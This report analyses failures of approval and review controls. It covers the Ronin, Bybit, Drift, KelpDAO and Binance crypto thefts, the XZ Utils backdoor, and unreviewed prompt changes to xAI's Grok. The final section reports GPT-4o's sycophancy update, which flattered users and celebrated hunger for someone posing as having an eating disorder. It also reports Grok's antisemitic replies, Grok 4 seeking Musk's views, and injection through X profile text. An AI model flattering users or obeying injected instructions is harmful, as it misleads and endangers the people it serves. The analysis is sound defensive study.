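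The mathematics proves only that *k* keys signed the message, not who used the keys or whether the signers understood it. The arrangement therefore protects the money only if the keys are under separate control and each signer knows what the message will do. At Ronin the keys were not under separate control, and at Bybit the signers did not know what they were signing. Errors are also harder to undo than at a bank, since nobody can order a blockchain to return a payment.

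### Ronin's fifth signature

Ronin processed the payments for Axie Infinity, a game whose players trade digital creatures. Players deposited ether in a bridge, which held it on Ethereum and credited them with the same amount on Ronin. To release the ether, the bridge needed signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that confirm its transactions.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and then worked through the company's systems to reach its four validators. This gave them four of the five signatures they needed.

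The attackers got the fifth signature from a validator run by the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's participants. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the DAO to help process free transactions, and the DAO gave the company permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On March 23, 2022, the attackers used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the signature, without needing anyone at the DAO to make a mistake that day.

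This is role drift through a temporary grant. The permission was only about four months old, so an annual access review could easily have missed it. An expiry date set in November would have removed it automatically.

The table estimates how much protection Ronin lost. It assumes that an attacker has an illustrative 5% chance of compromising any one organization, independently of the others, and that five separate organizations ran the validators Sky Mavis did not run.

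| Arrangement | Organizations an attacker must compromise | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine organizations hold one key each; five must sign | 5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| One organization holds four of the keys; five must sign | 2 | 1 in 88 |
| The same organization can also obtain a fifth signature | 1 | 1 in 20 |
| One organization holds four keys and can obtain no others; eight must sign | 5 | 1 in 670,000 |

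In this example, the forgotten permission made a theft about four times as likely, but the concentration of keys had already made it about 340 times as likely. Even if the permission had been revoked on time, the keys held by Sky Mavis and any one other organization would still have been enough to empty the bridge.

### Six days without an alarm

The attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the total at about $622 million. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis did not notice the theft until March 29, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company later admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. A daily comparison of the ether in the bridge with the amount owed to users would have shown the gap. This probably wouldn't have saved the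 money, but it would have let Sky Mavis close the bridge to new deposits sooner.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight and replaced its own validators. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network and could not sign. If each validator is unavailable 5% of the time, a five-of-nine rule almost never blocks withdrawals, but an eight-of-nine rule blocks them about 7% of the time. Adding validators eases this trade-off, and Ronin planned to expand from nine to 21 within months and eventually to more than 100. It also planned to require human action for very large withdrawals. The bridge was due to reopen on June 28, after one internal and two external audits.

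The small number of validators, which the company called the root cause, only partly explains the theft, because extra validators help only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had 150 validators, and 100 had to take part in each signature (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). On November 21, 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million using valid signatures that the network had never requested, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026).

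The validators had different operators but used the same third-party networking library. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* explains that a flaw in this library let the attacker run code on the validators' machines and extract their shares of the key. The attacker had registered a validator only the day before. It never joined the group allowed to sign, but it could connect to validators that had. Chainflip replaced its key every three days, too slowly to help.

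### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. On February 21, 2025, its staff began a routine transfer from this wallet to one used for more frequent payments. They prepared the transfer on the website of an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, which also collected the three required signatures. The signers used hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens that hold a key and sign without revealing it.

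The attackers entered through the supplier. In a statement reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe traced the attack to one developer's laptop. From there, the attackers hijacked temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login. They then altered a script that Safe's website sent to users' browsers.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the script did. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the script sent different content to the signing device while the web page still showed the intended transfer. It then restored the original details and attached the signature for the altered content, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. The altered content replaced the program governing the wallet with one the attackers had written. Once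 the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves and emptied the wallet.

The security firm Sygnia found that the script acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Anyone else testing the website would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. The attackers restored the clean script two minutes after the malicious transaction went through.

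Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the security firm CertiK's summary of a livestream he gave about two hours after the theft, Zhou said the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked correct. He had not checked the details on his hardware wallet before signing. The three signers added little to each other's checks because they all relied on the same page, just as Citibank's approvers had shared one screen and one mistaken rule.

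The investigation traced the Bybit break-in to Safe's developer, and Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reported that Bybit's own infrastructure was not compromised. Verichains, a second security firm, reached the same conclusions as Sygnia, according to DL News. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices. This was a reasonable guess, since a rule requiring three signatures should force an attacker to compromise three signers. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. The FBI had also attributed the Ronin theft to North Korean hackers.

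These cases suggest two tests of an approval rule. The first is how many parties an attacker must compromise. At Ronin and Bybit the answer was one, although the rules required five and three signatures respectively, and the compromised party at Bybit did not hold a key. The second is whether the system carries out what people approved. Bybit failed this test because its signers approved the transfer shown on the page while their keys signed a different transaction. A software release can fail it too, if it differs from the code that reviewers read.

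### Checking what the key will sign

The hardware wallet's screen gave the signers their best chance of seeing the difference. The device displays content it has received for signing, so the altered web page could not make it show the intended transfer instead. Communications of the ACM quotes an analyst who said the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Security researcher Taylor Monahan told Blockworks that the attack was entirely predictable, given the industry's long habit of signing data it can't read.

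This criticism is fair, but the check was harder than it suggests, and a signer who read every line might still have approved the transaction. Some hardware wallets show only a code instead of the transaction's individual fields. Rivas and colleagues point out that even when the fields are visible, most of the data means nothing to a human reader. The most important clue was a field set to 1 instead of 0, which meant that an outside program would run with power over the wallet. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same setting on January 14, five weeks earlier. The attackers had also named their program's function "transfer".

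Comparing cryptographic hashes is more reliable because nobody has to interpret the transaction data. The signer enters the intended transfer on a separate computer, which calculates the transfer's hash. The signer then compares this with the hash for the content on the hardware wallet. CertiK recommends a version of this in which a second device produces a readable code for the signer to compare. The signer should enter the details from Bybit's own instructions, because a computer that downloads the transaction from the supplier could receive the altered version and produce a matching code.

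Safe's server could probably have caught the mismatch too. If Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction is right, the server stored the intended transfer alongside a signature for different content. Checking the signature against the transfer would have revealed the mismatch after the first signature, before the other two were added. Bybit could have run a similar check, since it could read the signatures through Safe's service before anyone executed the transaction.

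Both the danger and the method had been seen before. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital by compromising several developers' devices. There too, the Safe website showed a legitimate transaction while the hardware wallets received a malicious one. CertiK notes that the staff checked the web page and simulated the transaction without finding anything wrong. CertiK still recommends simulation, but this makes sense only if the signer simulates the content that reached the hardware wallet, preferably on another machine.

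Hardware wallets can be compromised as well. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, describes thefts from more than 300 wallets that appear to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip that captured the secret phrase for recovering the keys and sent it over a mobile network. This attack stole keys rather than falsifying the screen, but it is a good reason for a company to buy its signers' devices from different suppliers. If three signers' devices came from one tampered shipment, an attacker would need to compromise only one party to get all three keys.

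### Approvals that outlast the decision

A signer can also approve something that takes effect much later, when circumstances have changed. Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million this way on April 1, 2026. A signed Solana transaction normally expires soon if nobody submits it, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely, which is useful when signers cannot all sign at once. BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's Security Council to sign malicious transactions in advance.

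Two signatures were enough to take over Drift's administrative powers. Blockaid, which sells a service that checks transactions before they go through, reports that Drift had recently replaced its signing group, but by March 30 the attacker had a signature from a member of the new one. Two days later, the attacker submitted two pre-signed transactions within seconds of each other and gained control.

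As at Ronin, the attacker used an approval that should have lapsed. The signers could have read the transaction more carefully, but Drift could also have made approvals expire or required a waiting period between the last signature and a change of administrator. A day's delay would have given the other three council members a chance to notice. Such a delay would be a poor rule for ordinary withdrawals, but few organizations need to replace their administrator within seconds.

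### False evidence for an honest verifier

KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether, lost about $292 million on April 18, 2026, through a bridge built with technology from the company LayerZero. The bridge released tokens once a verifier confirmed a matching transaction on another blockchain. It required only one verifier, run by LayerZero, and that verifier signed a forged message because the attackers had falsified the evidence it relied on.

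The attackers had begun on March 6 by deceiving a LayerZero developer. They used his access to alter the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data, then overwhelmed an outside data provider so that the verifier relied entirely on two altered servers. These servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, which therefore detected nothing wrong.

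Bybit's attackers had similarly hidden their work by leaving Safe's website unchanged for other users. A test is much weaker when an attacker can recognize it and return a clean result. LayerZero's monitoring would have been more useful if its requests had looked the same to the servers as the verifier's, or if it had compared the verifier's data with a source outside the company.

LayerZero and Kelp disagree about who was responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero's report describes it as the application's configuration, while Kelp said it was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). Kelp's reply makes the mistake easier to understand, since customers often assume that a supplier has checked its default settings, but a single verifier is no safer for being the default.

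### When no person approves

The Bybit theft was the largest on record until October 29, 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), Binance's own systems signed the attacker's transactions, and nobody stole its keys. The transfers came from hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay customers without a person approving each withdrawal. Donnelly's account may need revision, because Binance said two days after the theft that it had not yet established how the breach unfolded (*Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft*, EconoTimes, 2026).

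Adding human signers to every payment would be impractical. One of the wallets involved had made 18.9 million outgoing transfers, and people approving that many would soon stop reading them. A hard limit on how much can leave without a person's approval would work better. Most of the money left Binance in about twenty minutes, at more than $150 million a minute, and a limit could have interrupted the transfers before anyone understood the attack. The limit would have to cover the total across all hot wallets, and the system that signs payments must not be able to change it.

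Tomás Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, gives the example of a treasury that holds $20 million. If its everyday signing process can move all of the money, one failure can cost $20 million. Limiting that process to $1 million, and requiring genuinely independent approval for the rest, reduces the loss from the same failure to $1 million but doesn't make a break-in any less likely.

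### Changes since the thefts

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials, and changed its server to check that each signature matches the proposed transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz confirmed that the live service now rejects altered proposals whose signatures do not match, which is direct evidence that the fix blocks the method they reconstructed. But they caution that attackers who control the web page could also change what it displays. The attackers could then send the altered transaction to the server with a valid signature and disguise it for the remaining signers.

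The same three researchers argue that Bybit's wallet was more powerful than it needed to be. Bybit mostly used it to send ether and other tokens, but the wallet could also run arbitrary outside programs. A wallet that could only make transfers would have given signers a readable message and left the attackers no way to replace its governing program. This restriction is probably a stronger defense than training signers to recognize dangerous data, because it works even when every signer is careless. It would also make the wallet less flexible, since the company would need another procedure for anything unusual.

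LayerZero no longer allows its verifier to be the only one required on any connection. The company also requires several people to review changes to access permissions in its cloud systems, which makes it harder for someone with one stolen account to expand his own access. Requiring a second verifier would have stopped the Kelp theft, but only if that verifier had used its own data instead of reading from the same altered servers as the first.

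Kelp's emergency pause is the clearest case of a defense limiting the damage during an attack. A group of keyholders froze the service's main contracts about 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The freeze came too late to save the $292 million but blocked two further attempts. A company can reasonably require fewer people to stop transfers than to approve them, because a mistaken pause costs much less than a mistaken payment.

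There is less evidence that the changes have reduced theft overall. Tomás Rivas reports that CertiK counted 11 wallet compromises in November 2026, with losses of $207.6 million. That was far below October's total, but October included the Binance losses, and one very large theft can dominate a month's figures. The figures also don't record which victims compared hashes, limited their wallets or used independent verifiers, so they can't show whether those practices work.

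## The XZ Utils backdoor

In February 2024, someone using the name "Jia Tan" planted a backdoor (a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal login) in XZ Utils. They had no need to break in, unlike the thieves who reached Bybit's signers by breaking into a supplier, because the project's maintainer had given them the right to publish its releases. They had earned that right in about 17 months.

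### One volunteer's library

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. It became a basic part of Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble thousands of separate programs into an operating system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it.

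The most sensitive of these uses was indirect. Administrators log in to remote servers through SSH, and the usual SSH program, OpenSSH, does not use XZ's compression library. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. The modified version loaded a systemd library, which loaded XZ's. Code from a hobby project therefore ran inside the program that controls who may log in to a server.

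### From first patch to release rights

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to trace Jia Tan's rise. Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, in October 2021. That patch and the ones that followed were harmless. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. In May, someone called Dennis Ens began complaining too.

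Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested handing over part of the work. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The complaints were probably part of the attack. Security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, and they did not appear on the mailing list again.

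| Date | What Jia Tan could newly do |
| --- | --- |
| October 2021 | Propose changes for Collin to accept or reject |
| November 2022 | Receive bug reports, along with Collin |
| December 2022 | Add changes to the code without Collin's approval |
| March 2023 | Publish releases; receive reports from Google's automated bug-finding service |
| January 2024 | Control the project's website |

This was role drift, in which Jia Tan gained authority by earning trust. Each step was a reasonable response to good work, and Collin badly needed the help. But by March 2023 Jia Tan could write a change, approve it, release it, and receive many of the reports if something went wrong. XZ now had two maintainers, but either could act without the other's review.

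### Why reading the source was not enough

Anyone could read XZ's source code in its public repository, which records every change. Many distributions, however, built XZ from a release package, an archive the maintainer prepares for each new version. These packages normally contain files that the repository lacks, such as ready-made manuals and configuration scripts, which save the distributions some work.

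The attacker divided the backdoor between the project's repository and its release packages. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added most of it to the repository, disguised as test data. A compression program needs odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's notes had long included a warning that many such files had no readable source. Jia Tan's files did nothing by themselves. The part that activated them was only in the release packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, where it looked like a routine addition. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Jia Tan had made and signed both packages.

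People who read the repository were therefore reading different code from what the distributions built, much as Bybit's signers saw one transaction and signed another. Checking the package's signature would not have helped, because the signature was genuine and proved only that Jia Tan had made the package, not that the package matched the repository.

Few people may have been reading the repository anyway. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. One participant rejected the saying that enough eyes will find every bug, arguing that nobody is really reviewing open-source code.

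### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. Failed logins that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. He traced the symptoms to XZ's library and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found that XZ's release package differed from its repository. He warned the distributions privately on March 28 and the public the next day, 34 days after the first bad release.

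Freund had no duty to check XZ and no reason to distrust Jia Tan. His measurement was independent confirmation from outside the project, and it worked because it showed what the finished program did.

Other people had seen symptoms too. Red Hat's distributions began showing Valgrind errors on March 4. Jia Tan answered with a fake fix on March 8, then altered the backdoor the next day to remove the errors and published a second release. Kerviel had handled questions at Société Générale similarly, explaining each anomaly himself and then making it disappear.

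Luck played a large part in the discovery. The backdoor was slow, and Freund might not have noticed anything if it had been more efficient. It also contained countermeasures against investigation, so the delay did not appear when he first started the SSH server by hand. The attacker may also have been in a hurry. On February 29 a developer proposed that systemd stop loading XZ's library, which would apparently have defeated the attack. Discussion of the idea had begun in January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that it had pushed the attacker to move early.

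By the time Freund raised the alarm, the backdoored versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, where packages wait before a stable release, as well as Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the newer backdoored version the same day Freund gave his private warning. Bruce Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says the discovery came weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat's main releases. Otto Kekäläinen's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* also concludes that it reached few users.

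### Who was responsible

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case (last updated in July 2026), Mastronardi (2026) argues that nobody may ever do so. It is not even clear whether Jia Tan was one person or several.

*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) looked for clues in the project's code history, but such clues are weak because a developer can set the name and time attached to a change. Freund considered whether someone had taken over Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Cox found no indication that Collin had acted in bad faith.

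### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source twice under the same conditions gives exactly the same file. Outsiders can then recompile a program and confirm that it came from the published source. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian now blocks new packages from its testing branch if they fail this check, as well as updates that make an existing package unreproducible. More than 98% of the packages in testing already passed, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

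Debian's rule would probably not have stopped the XZ backdoor. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) points out that XZ already built reproducibly. Anyone who recompiled the malicious release package would have obtained the same malicious program, and the check would have reported a match. The check can reveal tampering between the source and the finished program, but the attacker had tampered with the source package.

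Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the release package and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Comparing the source files directly is less useful because they often differ for innocent reasons. Most of those differences do not affect the finished program, so Malka's comparison would not show them, but it would have shown the XZ backdoor.

Malka is a developer of NixOS, a distribution that shipped the backdoored version, although its SSH program did not load XZ's library. NixOS had to build XZ from the release package first, because building it from the repository required a tool that itself depended on XZ. Malka's second build would run later, once the other tools existed. Arch Linux did not have this problem and switched to building XZ from the repository on the day of Freund's private warning.

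Another option is to make the release package reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that this would let people spend their auditing time on the source code. PostgreSQL already does this, but each project's maintainers have to cooperate, and at XZ one of them was the attacker. A project without a reproducible package would look suspicious only if most other projects had one.

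Attackers would also adapt. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), an exchange on a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the whole backdoor there. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed sooner. That advantage is real but perhaps not large, since most of this backdoor sat in the repository for almost five weeks.

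Open Source Security (2025), introducing an interview with Kekäläinen, called the attack "nearly impossible" to detect. This claim is more convincing about people reading files than about a computer comparing two builds. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build from one another, a defense that does not rely on detection. In the case of XZ, this keeps the hidden material out of the finished library.

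### Signed records of how a release was made

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software as it passes from developer to users. One of its main tools is provenance, a record signed by the system that builds a file. The record contains the file's hash and identifies the source and build steps that produced it. A distribution decides in advance what the record should contain and rejects a package if the record is missing or does not match, as SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* explains.

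A build record, which the developer should not be able to forge, shows what went into a package, whereas a developer's signature, such as Jia Tan's, shows who vouches for it. If distributions had accepted XZ only with a record showing that a trusted build system had built it from the official repository using the expected steps, they would have rejected both malicious packages. SLSA makes a similar argument about the event-stream attack, in which the attacker published a malicious version of a program without changing its public source.

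This defense has the same limit as building from the repository. A maintainer who puts the whole backdoor in the official source can still get an accurate record of a malicious build. SLSA's guidelines do not claim to protect users from a producer who intentionally makes malicious software.

Adoption is uneven. SUSE, which sells a Linux distribution, reports in its *SLSA* document that its build service meets the source requirements for the top level of an older version of SLSA, including review by two people. But participants in the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe gave in-toto, a system for making such records, as an example of a tool that exists but is not usable. A 2025 US executive order required software suppliers to provide machine-readable records, but a later order withdrew the requirement. One participant in the meeting said that some companies were making their projects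 open source just to avoid the paperwork.

### Two-party review with one maintainer

In November 2025, SLSA released version 1.2 of its guidelines, which added four levels for how a project manages its source code (SLSA, 2025). At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change in a protected branch, such as the one used for releases. According to SLSA's *Source*, if someone edits a change during review, the reviewers must approve the edited version too.

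At XZ, this would have required Collin to approve the disguised test files. He might well have done so, because he could not have judged them by reading them. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked a small typo that disabled a security feature in another change, on February 28, 2024. The record lists Collin as the person who added that change, though someone may have forged the record. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* places both collusion and tricking a reviewer outside the scope of the guidelines.

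Two-party review of the repository would also have missed the part of the backdoor that was only in the release package. Requiring build records as well would have been much stronger, because the attacker would then have had to show Collin the activating code or conceal it in another change that he would approve.

The usual objection to two-party review is that a project with one maintainer has nobody to do the second review. In an April 2025 post, SLSA's developers called the practice "controversial" and said that disagreement had kept it out of earlier versions (SLSA, 2025). Companies often adopt it early, but small projects can find it very difficult. The developers therefore made it the highest level, so that a single maintainer could still reach the first three.

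XZ's history strengthens the objection. In June 2022, a two-party rule would have required Collin to find a second trusted person, and the obvious candidate was Jia Tan. With more patience, the attacker could have built up a second account and used one to approve the other's changes. Under SLSA, projects are supposed to make sure that nobody controls two accounts with review rights, but a volunteer who knows his contributors only by email can't easily check this. Hamer and colleagues report that some organizations now check the identity of every maintainer whose code they use. These checks make fake accounts harder to use, but they conflict with the open-source custom of judging contributors by their work.

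The distributions and companies that depend on a small library are better placed to supply the second reviewer, because they have staff and can choose someone the maintainer has never met. SLSA's developers suggest that reviewers concentrate on security rather than details such as variable names. For a library like XZ, a reviewer could start with unreadable files and anything that affects how a release is built.

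## Changes to deployed chatbots at xAI and OpenAI

The XZ attacker spent 17 months earning the right to publish releases alone. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one employee already had that kind of power in February 2025 and used it to change the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, so a bad instruction soon affects many people. Two worse incidents followed at xAI by July. OpenAI had a different problem in April of that year, when it released an update to ChatGPT after a long review, despite doubts from its own testers.

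### Two changes without review

The February change added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. X users found the line because xAI let anyone read the prompt, and the company removed it after they complained. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said Musk was not involved and blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In a since-deleted post quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Babuschkin wrote that the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

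Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should. His claim holds for detection, since outsiders read the prompt and xAI fixed it, but no control had made the employee wait for a second person to approve the change. A rule that depends on employees absorbing the company's culture will fail first with new staff.

By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone got around it. The company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and directed the bot that replies on X to give a particular answer on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours that day, people who asked Grok about other things received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

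xAI explained itself the following night, saying that its review process "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review (VentureBeat carried the statement). It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The promise of extra checks suggests that the earlier review was a step xAI expected employees to follow, not a hard block that kept unreviewed changes from going live.

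xAI did not say who made the May change or how, and those details remain undisclosed. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that the company did not explain how the person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. Its statement strongly implied an insider without plainly calling the person an employee, Gizmodo observed. Nor had xAI clarified whether the same change lay behind a reply in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, according to The Decoder (2025).

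These gaps make it hard to judge the remedy. If someone used a colleague's password, as investigators allege happened at Punjab National Bank, xAI needed better control of its accounts. If an administrator switched off the review requirement, xAI needed to protect that setting. If a senior person told staff to skip the review, more checks on employees would not have helped much.

The May replies were so odd that monitoring should have been the easiest promise to keep. Suppose a phrase normally appears in one reply in 10,000, and a bad prompt raises that to one in 20. In a random sample of 200 replies, the average number containing the phrase would rise from 0.02 to 10. A program could take such a sample every few minutes and raise an alarm whenever a phrase became far more common than on previous days. Breaking news would cause some false alarms, but a person could quickly dismiss those by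 checking what users had asked.

### July 2025 and the instructions nobody had published

The next failure came less than eight weeks later, on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI was still removing posts the next day (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*).

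xAI traced the trouble to an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and Maginative reports that it lasted 16 hours. In an apology late on Friday, July 11, the company said the update had introduced deprecated code, meaning old code that developers are supposed to stop using. This code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. xAI ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, those were close to instructions to join in.

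The measures promised in May did not cover this route well. xAI had published Grok's prompts, but Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in them. The extra checks were meant for employees who edited the prompt, but these instructions came through a software update. In its explanation, xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed that update. A reviewer could have approved it in good faith, because a change to a code path can bring old instructions back into use without showing their text.

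It is unclear what the monitoring team contributed. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. If that means before noon Pacific time, Grok kept running for at least three hours after the company noticed them.

The public prompt also led outsiders to suspect a different line. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a published instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 10, Willison guessed that this instruction and a neighboring one had caused the problem. Two days later, he learned that xAI blamed instructions he could not have seen. His guess was reasonable, and the published line may still have contributed.

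The prompt was probably not the whole cause either. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism with a small prompt change. Musk said on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If they are right, training had left Grok easy to push into such output, and better prompt review would have stopped the prompt change without making the model less susceptible.

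The most useful check for a failure like July's is to compare the finished prompt with the last version that people approved. Before each release, a program can assemble the complete text the model will receive, from every file and code path, and flag any differences. This would have revealed the old instructions no matter which part of the software supplied them. Citibank discovered the Revlon mistake in a similar way, from its cash records.

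### What outsiders can learn from a public prompt

Of xAI's three bad changes, only the one in February was discovered because people read the prompt. At the time, users could get the prompt from Grok itself, and that text was presumably close to what xAI was running. The GitHub repository holds a copy, which xAI was still updating by hand in July 2025. The repository is therefore a poor defense against a change like the one in May, because someone who sneaks an instruction into the live prompt has no reason to copy it to GitHub.

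Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. It would be better still if Grok's servers loaded only prompts that are already public, because an unpublished change could then not take effect. This rule resembles the build records that might have stopped the XZ attack, and it has a similar weakness, since outsiders would need some way to confirm that the servers follow it.

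When xAI first published the prompts, commenters on the forum frontpage pointed out that nothing proved they were the ones in use, or the only ones. Later evidence suggests they were not the only ones. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing instructions for several characters, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist whose job was to convince users. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an undated listing on a site that tracks software projects, says the repository was last changed six months earlier, so the public copy was out of date unless xAI had left its live prompts unchanged for that long.

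A report that xAI staff merged an outsider's joke change into the repository remains unconfirmed. The frontpage discussion links to the repository's third proposed change but does not say that anyone accepted it. A merge would probably not have altered Grok's behavior, since xAI copied prompts from its own systems to GitHub and not the other way round. It would still have suggested that staff did not read proposed changes carefully.

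Even a complete and current prompt omits the material that software adds to each conversation. In December 2024 Willison described Johann Rehberger's finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Attackers who hid instructions in text that Grok would read could use those details to target particular people. xAI closed Rehberger's reports as "Informational". IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users exploited the text of X profiles to make Grok post offensive messages. Nobody at xAI had to approve the profile text, and it would not have appeared in the repository.

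The prompt also does not show what a model learned in training. Grok 4, which xAI released a day after the antisemitic posts, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. On July 15 xAI published a new instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis. The repository made the correction easy to see, but people had found the behavior by watching what Grok searched for.

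Public prompts are most useful for choices a company makes deliberately and is willing to defend. In the first prompts it made public, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", Newsday reported. Readers could debate whether that was a good instruction before it caused any trouble.

### OpenAI's update and the testers' doubts

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Nobody bypassed the company's review process for new versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that these normally go through automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests, and hours of conversation with in-house experts. The company then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions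 with those of people on the old one.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and separate tests could not show this combined effect.

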